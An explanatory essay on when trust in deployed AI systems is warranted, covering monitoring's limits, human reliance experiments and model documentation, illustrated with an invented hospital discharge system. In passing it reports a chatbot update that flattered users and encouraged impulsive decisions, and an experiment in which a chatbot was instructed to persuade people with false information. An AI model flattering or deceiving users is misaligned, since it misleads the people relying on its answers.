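# How organisations can earn justified trust in the AI systems they deploy

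## What makes trust in an AI system justified, and why is monitoring not enough?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in philosophy, computer science and regulation, concerns when people have good reason to depend on an AI system and what the organisations behind it can do to supply such reasons. These organisations include developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them on their own customers, staff, patients or citizens, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants with AI. Some organisations do both.

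Organisations often cite monitoring as a reason to trust a deployed AI system, meaning that they watch its behaviour to detect failures. They can also publish documentation and test results, argue a case for safety, let outsiders inspect the system, or agree to compensate the people it harms. Any of these may make people more confident, but judging whether their confidence is better founded requires a fairly precise idea of what trust is.

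Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to draft discharge instructions, which tell patients what medicines to take, at what dose, and which symptoms mean they should return. A nurse or doctor reads each draft before the patient gets it. The hospital claims that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 reaches a patient with a harmful error. If it discharges 20,000 patients a year, the claim could be true even if 19 of them went home with an instruction that could hurt them.

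### Trust in a claim

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) starts from a definition that sociologists use for trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. In the paper's version for AI, a person who trusts a system believes that it will keep to a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit commitment about how it behaves. A claim is a contract that explicitly states what a system does, for whom and under which conditions. Trusting a system then means believing that it will do what its developer or deployer claims, and accepting the risk that it will not.

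Tying trust to a specific claim is useful because people rarely trust a tool for everything. Jacovi and colleagues quote a researcher who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones full of images. They also compare two models that each get half of a set of yes-or-no cases right. One errs at random, while the other errs mostly on certain kinds of case, which the user can learn from an explanation. The user of the second model can therefore tell when to believe it. In the hospital example, an average of 1 in 1,000 could hide a much worse rate among, say, patients on blood thinners, and a nurse who knew that would know which drafts to read twice.

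Trust also requires risk. On this account, a person trusts a system only if they think a bad outcome is possible and would mind if it happened. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks a default, while the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate that they did not deserve. Someone who already knows the answer, or loses nothing if the machine gets it wrong, is not trusting it, so Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

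Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what someone claims it can do, whatever anyone believes. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use the word both for an objective attribute and for a person's perception of it. If trustworthiness is a fact about the system and trust is an attitude towards it, people can trust a system more or less than it deserves. People who trust a system beyond its abilities misuse it, and people who trust it too little leave a good tool unused. Distrust of a bad system is a good result, and a developer who cares about the outcome should want it.

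### Testing whether trust is warranted

Sociologists usually call trust between people justified if the trusted person did what they were trusted to do. Jacovi and colleagues use a stricter, causal standard. They call trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust.

Trust in a model is unwarranted if it rests on a polished interface, even when the model is excellent. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, but the interface does not improve the predictions. A user who trusts the model because it looks professional would go on trusting it if someone put a worse model behind the same interface. In one study, an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

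The definition suggests measuring trust, changing how well the system works, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. In the invented hospital, the first measurement might be how many drafts the nurses sign without opening the patient's record. The hospital then switches to a version of the system that makes ten times as many harmful errors but has the same layout, tone and hospital logo. If the nurses soon start opening records again, their earlier trust depended on the quality of the drafts. If they keep signing at the same rate, it depended on something else, perhaps the fluent prose or management's approval of the purchase.

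Most patients' trust fails the same test. Each patient sees one sheet, once, so most would not notice a tenfold rise in errors, and their trust would not change. This is true even of a patient whose own sheet is correct. For a patient's trust to be warranted, somebody else has to detect the decline, and then the patient has to be told or the system withdrawn.

This test is hard to run in practice because no hospital may send bad instructions to real patients to see who notices. It could use old records, but then nobody would be at risk, and by the definition above there is no trust to measure without risk. Jacovi and colleagues require only that the manipulation be possible in theory, and they admit that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped. Experiments on users can partly make this distinction.

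Something close to the test happened by accident in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic shipped three unrelated changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, in March and April, and that each affected a different share of users on its own schedule. The programmer Willison (2026) singled out a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, which made the tool seem forgetful. The models themselves had not got worse. Users complained for six weeks before Anthropic explained the cause, and Fortune (2026) reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

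The system got worse, and at least some people came to trust it less. The evidence for this loss of trust is weak, because nobody measured trust beforehand, reporters hear mostly from the angriest customers, and Fortune describes pricing changes that may also have upset people. Still, these customers could judge the system's work, which discharged patients mostly cannot do.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

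Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a nurse with thirty discharges to finish before noon may sign drafts she does not trust, because she has no time to check them. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person can do this by luck, or because a colleague caught the error, so appropriate reliance on a given day does not prove that trust is warranted.

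Some philosophers use "reliance" differently, and hold that people can only ever rely on machines, not trust them. Ryan (2020) argues this most fully in *In AI We Trust*, against a European Commission expert group that wanted AI itself to be trustworthy. He finds that in all the main accounts of trust, A is confident that B will do something, thinks B competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. AI can meet those conditions. But most accounts add that A may feel betrayed if B fails, and that B acts either from goodwill towards A or from a sense of what B owes A. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these further conditions. When a lift breaks down, for example, people are disappointed but not betrayed. He also borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may be able to rely on him, but they would be wrong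 to say that they trust him.

Ryan worries about blame as well as wording. If a hospital calls its drafting system trustworthy and the system then harms someone, the description invites people to blame the machine, when the responsibility belongs to those who built, bought and deployed it. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, goes further, arguing that trust holds between peers and that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people can find out how likely it is to do its task. Societies already hold banks and governments to account through records of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people in them are far harder to inspect than software. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* applies the objection to medicine and concludes that the AI systems doctors and patients use can be reliable but never trustworthy.

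Jacovi and colleagues answer that people do attribute intentions to AI, so "reliance" misdescribes their attitude. This is probably right about psychology, but it does not answer Ryan's objection, because he can reply that those people are mistaken. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) offers a tidier solution, the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

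Much of this disagreement is about terminology. A person can believe a claim about a system, and accept the risk that it is false, without the system having any goodwill. Ryan would call this reliance rather than trust, but the causal test applies whichever term we use. His point about responsibility still holds. Someone is always responsible for a claim, and they can lie, cut corners or pay damages. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations.

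One weakness in Bryson's position is that patients do not know how often a drafting system errs, even if it may be possible to know. They depend on someone to keep the records, count the errors and report the count honestly.

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2020) observe that the public is rarely in a position to assess a particular AI system, although most writing on trusted AI imagines a user doing so. People are subject to AI more than they use it, often without noticing, and they lack the expertise and time to assess every system that affects them. They also cannot refuse it, so their distrust exerts little market pressure. They can instead trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that bind organisations and the resources for enforcing those rules. Knowles and Richards stress that this is not trust in the companies. Similarly, patients do not examine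 a surgeon's qualifications, because a system exists that is supposed to keep unqualified people out of the operating theatre.

On this view, the public needs to know that somebody with the right skills can examine an AI system and has the authority to act on what they find, but it does not need to understand how the system works. Knowles and Richards suspect that explaining this to the public erodes trust, because it implies that checking the system is the public's job. They agree with Bryson that people need not trust individual AI systems. They also disagree with Ryan less than it seems, because an institution is made up of people who owe duties to others.

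Their paper argues from social theory and reports no data on public opinion. The causal test also reveals a gap in the argument. People judge institutions through symbols, such as a white coat or a certificate on the wall. If inspections stopped but the certificates stayed up, public trust might not change. Jacovi and colleagues exclude trust in developers from their definition because it is trust between people, so applying the test to institutions extends it beyond that definition, but the extension seems worthwhile. Trust in an institution is warranted only if a worsening system would trigger something, such as a sanction, a recall or a public finding, that eventually lowered that trust.

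### Who has to trust whom

If trust runs through people and organisations, each of them depends on somebody else's view of the system, and every view is partial.

A user such as the nurse has to trust the hospital that chose the system. She has the draft and the patient's record in front of her, so she can catch a wrong dose. But she cannot see the drafts on other wards, and she may never have seen the test results the hospital relied on when it bought the system.

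The hospital in turn has to trust the developer. It sees its own drafts, corrections and complaints, but not failures at other hospitals or the data behind the model. It may not hear that the system has changed. When OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, it did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this was a mistake and that it had included too little information in its release notes.

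Developers do not know how customers use a model unless the deployer tells them, according to one finding reported in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It gathered views from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the hospital's case, the developer might never learn that a ward had started using the drafts for children.

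The patient is an affected person, someone the system acts for or about, whether or not they use it. Affected people have to trust the deployer, but they usually see the least information about the system. The patient, for example, gets a sheet of paper that may not mention AI.

A regulator has to trust both organisations, at least for the evidence they hand over. It can have legal powers that nobody else in the chain has, but it arrives late and has to work from the records others kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, notes that many developers keep logs for a short time or not at all, that reconstructing an incident may require access to a proprietary system, and that investigating bodies often lack the technical staff.

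### What monitoring does, and where it stops

Monitoring helps with all this up to a point. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in use. They sort it by what it is used to check: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, whether attackers can abuse it, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring draws on data about where organisations have integrated a model and how much they use it, data from the applications built on it, and reports of impacts and incidents. NIST's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for monitoring of this kind.

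Organisations have good reason to monitor their AI systems after release, and a hospital that did not monitor its drafting system would be negligent. Tests before release happen in a controlled setting, the same input can produce different outputs, and real users do things that testers never imagined. Jacovi and colleagues regard the cases a system handles in production as the most faithful sample of its general behaviour, as long as the mix of cases does not shift over time.

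But monitoring detects problems after they have occurred. OpenAI's April 2025 update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This was a quick response, but everyone who used the new version over those days had already received its advice. Similarly, if the hospital discovers an error on Sunday, the patient may already have taken the tablet concerned on Friday.

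A second difficulty is deciding what to look for. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were positive. People tend to approve of agreeable answers, so thumbs-up ratings could not show whether the model was helpful or merely flattering, and OpenAI had also used those ratings to train the update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) states the general point formally: measurement fails whenever the available measures cannot distinguish a failing state from a working one.

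Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it is often unclear what to monitor. They also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The hospital could fall into this habit by relying on its log of nurses' corrections to drafts, which is easy to collect and looks relevant. But the hospital's claim is about the errors nurses missed, and the log records only those they caught. Corrections could fall because the drafts improved or because tired nurses missed more errors. To find out which, the hospital would need to have clinicians recheck a sample of finished sheets, or follow up with patients at home. Rao and colleagues report that such verified answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

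Monitoring can reveal a failure that nobody anticipated when users complain, as they did with Claude Code, but the signal may be faint. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier episode in which users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company could not easily tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, and found three infrastructure bugs. Complaints also depend on users recognising a bad answer, and a patient who feels ill after taking the wrong dose may well blame the illness rather than the dose.

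The remaining limit, which matters most for trust, is that the organisation that wants to be trusted usually holds the monitoring results. Better instruments would not remove this limit. Rao and colleagues heard that companies have few incentives to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that some parties have reason to withhold facts that would be useful to society but awkward for themselves. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

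Organisations can also have good reasons for secrecy. A hospital cannot hand discharge sheets to anyone who asks, because they are medical records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that keeping less personal data makes it harder to trace a failure to its source, but keeping fuller logs puts more private information at risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing what went wrong, but the explanations of these failures come largely from the companies themselves, which chose what to investigate and what to publish. Suppose the invented hospital announces that a year of monitoring has found no harmful errors in its discharge sheets. A patient can't tell from the announcement whether there were no such errors, nobody rechecked the sheets, or somebody did and the hospital left out the result.

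## Does people's trust follow how well a system works?

Surveys find that most people are wary of AI and of the companies that build it, yet more and more of them use it. Neither finding shows whether people trust the systems that deserve it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this more directly by varying how often a system is right and observing what people do with its advice.

### What people tell pollsters

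Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the market research firm EMARKETER, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately. Experts at universities were much more likely to lack confidence than those in industry.

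When Pew asked the public again in February 2026, 59% of 5,119 adults lacked confidence, the same share as before, although chatbot use had risen from 33% to 49% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The total stayed flat because lack of confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups can use the same chatbots, so politics probably explains these shifts better than any change in the products. In a June 2026 CNN poll that used different wording, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users, according to Good Morning America.

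*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, funded by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Participants answered the question "How willing are you to trust AI?", which in some versions named a use such as healthcare. Of those who answered, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. The share who were willing ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. In the 17 countries with earlier data, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024.

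None of this shows whether trust is warranted, meaning caused by how well a system works. A respondent who hears "AI" may think of a chatbot, a hiring tool or a film. Even if everyone had the same system in mind, the survey has no measure of its accuracy to compare with their answers. Willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024, although chatbots improved a good deal. People may have trusted AI too much at first, in which case the fall could be a correction. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience taught people about AI's limits, but a run of alarming news stories could also explain the decline.

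Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In the same survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to decide whether a patient can safely take both medicines in each of 100 pairs, and an AI system answers yes or no for each pair. The system is right in 80 cases. She accepts 75 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a yes-or-no answer means giving the opposite one, so she is right in the 75 cases where she accepted a right answer and the 5 where she rejected a wrong one. Her total is 80, the same as the system's without her.

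More generally, let p be the share of cases in which the system is right, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Her accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

She does better than the system only if the mistakes she catches, (1 − p)(1 − b), outnumber the right answers she rejects, p(1 − a). Here both are 5 in 100, so she does no better than the system. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

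Now the hospital adds a badge to the screen saying "clinically validated", and the pharmacist starts to accept every answer. She still gets 80 out of 100 right. Her agreement with the system rises from 90% to 100%, and she would probably report more trust in it, so the badge would look like a success in a study that measured only agreement or stated trust. But she used to accept 94% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and that 19-point gap is now gone. If an update cuts the system to 60 right answers in 100, she will get 60 right with the badge, instead of the 66 she would have got at her old acceptance rates.

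*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance case by case. In most, people decided in steps, typically answering alone before they saw the AI's answer, which lets researchers tell those who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so results from this field may not carry over to pharmacists. Questions with more than two options need a further measure, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

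### Learning from a track record

The most obvious way to make trust follow accuracy is to let people see how often a system is right. In 2019, Yin and colleagues showed that people rely more on a model that researchers describe as more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin later found that a model's stated confidence changes what people believe about its answers, but the accuracy people observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept those answers (summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026).

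People can observe accuracy only if somebody tells them the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In the largest of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice from an AI assistant on five of them. Some students held a conversation with the assistant and others saw a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with the others. Half the students learned the correct answer after each round. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

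Students' trust followed an assistant's accuracy only when they were told the correct answers. Among those who held conversations and got this feedback, the assistant that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust also tended to start high and fall with bad experience, rather than build up with good experience. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students seem to have partly noticed the difference in accuracy, since they rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often, but the two assistants persuaded them almost equally often on the last question (90% and 89%).

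The 67% of students whose trust led them to abandon a correct answer had good reason to trust the assistant, which had been right four times out of four. In the first experiment, where the students were unsure about the last question, 96% of them accepted a false answer from an assistant with a perfect record. A track record is evidence about the system as a whole, and it does not help anyone spot the particular case in which the system is wrong. People can therefore have warranted trust in a system and still rely on it inappropriately.

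These were students, with little at stake, facing a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade them by any means, including false information. Real systems fail more subtly. The hospital from the previous section, for example, claims fewer than 1 harmful error in 1,000 discharge drafts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a nurse who handled 30 drafts a day and learned of every error immediately would see one about every 33 days. If errors became ten times as common, she would see one every three or four days, and might notice the change after a couple of weeks. In practice she hears about few of the errors, so she is closer to the students who got no feedback.

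People may also lose track of their own uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people declined to answer hard questions much less often once they could consult an AI. This held in a study of 310 people in which the AI's answers were all wrong, and in another in which participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The advice also nearly doubled their confidence.

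### Explanations and sources

If feedback is rare, a system might instead help users judge each answer, and the best-known way to try this is to give explanations. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not improve the team's performance beyond what a simple confidence score achieved.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the exercise with text from modern chatbots. 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants received no feedback. The last column of the table shows their average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

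| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

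The benefit of sources depends on people using them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of answers right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so the sources may have helped less than this gap suggests. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which may not be true outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer weakly.

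Trust itself may discourage checking. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant who looked at the evidence explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An organisation that raises its users' trust may therefore weaken one of its own safeguards.

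Explanations worked much better in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation written by a chatbot got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's right answers (89%, compared with 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48%, compared with 28%). Those who saw explanations written by human experts got 55.5% right.

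The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. Twenty-seven people gave an answer on their own, revised it after seeing the AI's answer, and revised it again after seeing an explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the AI's answer. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation or heat map, which did not change their accuracy.

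The difference plausibly arises because a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text, whereas an explanation of an unfamiliar fact mostly adds more unfamiliar facts. The responses to Theta's explanations fit this reading. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that implied about half. But the LSAT result rests on 20 people per group and should be replicated before a hospital or a bank relies on it.

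### Showing uncertainty

A system could also mark its low-confidence answers. This should help if the marks fall mostly on wrong answers and users know what to do when they see a mark, but neither condition is easy to meet.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with high uncertainty. Shading words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as if the answer had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Because current models are often confident when they are wrong, the researchers deliberately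 used typical uncertainty estimates rather than good ones. Better estimates might have helped more.

Users also interpret the same confidence indicator differently. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took it as the probability that the answer was correct, some as agreement among sources, and some as a sign that the AI had already verified its answer. In the accompanying experiment, the indicators changed trust only slightly. Trust fell most when an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong, which gives developers some reason to err towards lower confidence scores.

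Hedged wording has a similar problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. In the terms of the pharmacist's example, hedging lowered both a and b. Numerical confidence scores shifted acceptance towards high-confidence answers, as intended, but in one study this did not improve decisions, because the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people.

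### Labels and warnings

A certification label gives people information about the system rather than about a particular answer. Scharowski and colleagues found in 2023 that people said they would trust and use an AI system more if it carried one. Results since then have been mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites evidence that labels raise trust, while *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists some studies that found no effect and others in which seals made shoppers trust websites more. The same paper describes a proposed "trust tipping point", where labels raise trust only in systems that already seem fairly untrustworthy.

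Whichever of these results holds up, researchers would need an experiment to show that the extra trust was warranted. They would put the label on a good system for some people and on a bad system for others, then check whether people still noticed the difference. A label also looks the same on every output, so it cannot help the pharmacist find the 20 wrong answers. It could help her hospital choose a better system, provided that worse systems cannot get the label.

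Legislators have begun to consider warning labels meant to lower people's trust in AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no banner, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the warning also described the harm this can do. The statement that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings lowered stated trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

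*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study that found this gap between opinion and behaviour in people using an expert system, an early kind of AI that gave specialist advice. Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

### What helps people catch errors

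No method works everywhere. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. The methods that have worked, such as feedback, sources that people open and arguments that state their premises, all give users something other than the AI's own assurance to check an answer against. Feedback mainly teaches people which system to trust, whereas sources and checkable arguments can expose a single wrong answer. Fluent explanations of unfamiliar facts and citations that nobody opens mostly raise acceptance, and there is no good evidence yet that badges do more than raise acceptance. Hedging lowers acceptance generally, and warnings may change only what people say.

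The hospital could act on this with fairly little effort. The system could show the line of the patient's record that each dose in a discharge draft came from, so that a nurse could check the dose in seconds. The hospital already needs clinicians to recheck a sample of signed sheets to test its claim, and those clinicians could tell the ward which errors they found. It would then be worth measuring whether nurses caught more wrong doses, because a survey of how much they liked the system might give the same result whether or not they did.

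## What can documentation show?

A nurse can check a single dose against a patient's record, but a hospital choosing an AI system has to judge the whole system, mostly from the developer's documentation. Some documents state what a system does precisely enough that an outsider could disprove a false claim. Others run to hundreds of pages without making clear which version of the system they describe.

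### The main kinds of document

Most of the standard formats date from around 2020. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with the model card, a short document that breaks down a model's test results by group, so that readers can see poor results for some people even when the average is good. Researchers at IBM proposed factsheets for AI services, modelled on suppliers' declarations that other kinds of products meet a standard. In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the algorithms their city governments used. System cards became common a few years later, as developers began to sell products that combine a model with filters, tools and standing instructions.

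| Document | What it describes | Typical contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who collected the data, how, from whom, and what it suits | People who train or test models on it |
| Model card | A trained model | Intended uses, test results by group, known limits | Developers who build on the model |
| System card | A model or a whole product | Risk tests, safeguards, remaining weaknesses | Researchers, regulators, expert customers |
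| Supplier factsheet | An AI service for sale | Purpose, performance, safety, security | Buyers |
| Algorithm register | Systems that a public body uses | Purpose, data, human oversight, a contact | Citizens and journalists |

Suppose the hospital wants to use its drafting system on the children's ward. A datasheet might show that the training records came only from adults, and a model card might show that nobody had tested the model on children's doses. The system card might describe a filter that flags unusual doses using limits set for adults. If the hospital is public and its government keeps a register, parents could look up what the system does and whom to ask about it.

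Formats for documenting AI systems have multiplied, but developers don't always fill them in carefully. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names a dozen formats, including "AI nutrition facts". *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

No single document can serve everyone. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors want to know about a company's financial risks, governments about effects on society, and researchers about safety and security. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. Their point is hard to dispute, though they both have a stake in better reporting. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations,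 and Allison-Hope advises it.

### What makes a statement checkable

In 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that ethical principles gave outsiders no way to hold AI developers to their word. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for others to test against evidence, and proposed ways to support them, including outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws.

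The hospital might tell its patients, "Our AI system produces safe, accurate discharge instructions, and a clinician reviews every one." This promise is nearly impossible to disprove, because "safe" has no threshold and a two-second glance could count as a review. A checkable version would have six parts.

| Part | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| System version | Drafting system 4.2, with the hospital's own settings of 3 March |
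| Measured quantity | Fewer than 1 signed sheet in 1,000 has a harmful error, meaning a wrong medicine, a wrong dose or a missing warning that could injure the patient |
| Conditions | Adults leaving medical and surgical wards; sheets in English; a nurse or doctor has read the draft |
| Evidence | Two pharmacists from outside the wards rechecked 4,000 randomly chosen signed sheets against patients' records and found no harmful errors; full method attached |
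| Named owner | The medical director, who must withdraw the claim if it stops being true |
| Expiry date | 31 December, or the day anyone changes the system, if that comes first |

Each part removes a possible excuse. Without a version, the hospital could answer any bad result by saying that the system had changed since. Without a definition of harmful error, it could decide afterwards that a particular mistake did not count. Readers can see from the conditions that the figure may not hold for children, and a statistician can use the evidence to check whether 4,000 sheets are enough to support such a low rate. Naming an owner gives people someone to complain to. The expiry date matters because a claim can become false while the document is still on the website.

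Some statements look like evidence but give readers nothing to check. The business software company HubSpot reports that a named security firm tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them. Staufer and colleagues found no description of the method or the results, so a buyer can't tell whether Breeze passed.

Even thorough documents often fail to identify the exact version of the model they describe. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic's safety document names a fixed version that customers can select, but some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the version they are using is the one the company tested.

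OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can select dated versions of GPT-5, but the card does not specify which of them produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so readers need the date of a test to know which release was tested.

One person scored the companies and a co-author then checked the evidence, both using only public information. They showed that customers have to take a company's word that it serves the model it tested, but not that any company serves a different one. It is technically possible to let customers check. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who wrote down the code can later confirm that they are using the same version. The hospital could also use its contract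 to ask for a fixed version and for notice before any change.

### What AI developers disclose

The broadest attempt to measure disclosure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other AI systems are built. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked the same 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies. Thirty-four questions concern the data, labour and computing power used to build the company's main model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and its effects. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct errors or disclose more.

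The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on computing power and its environmental effects, and 29% on the models' impact.

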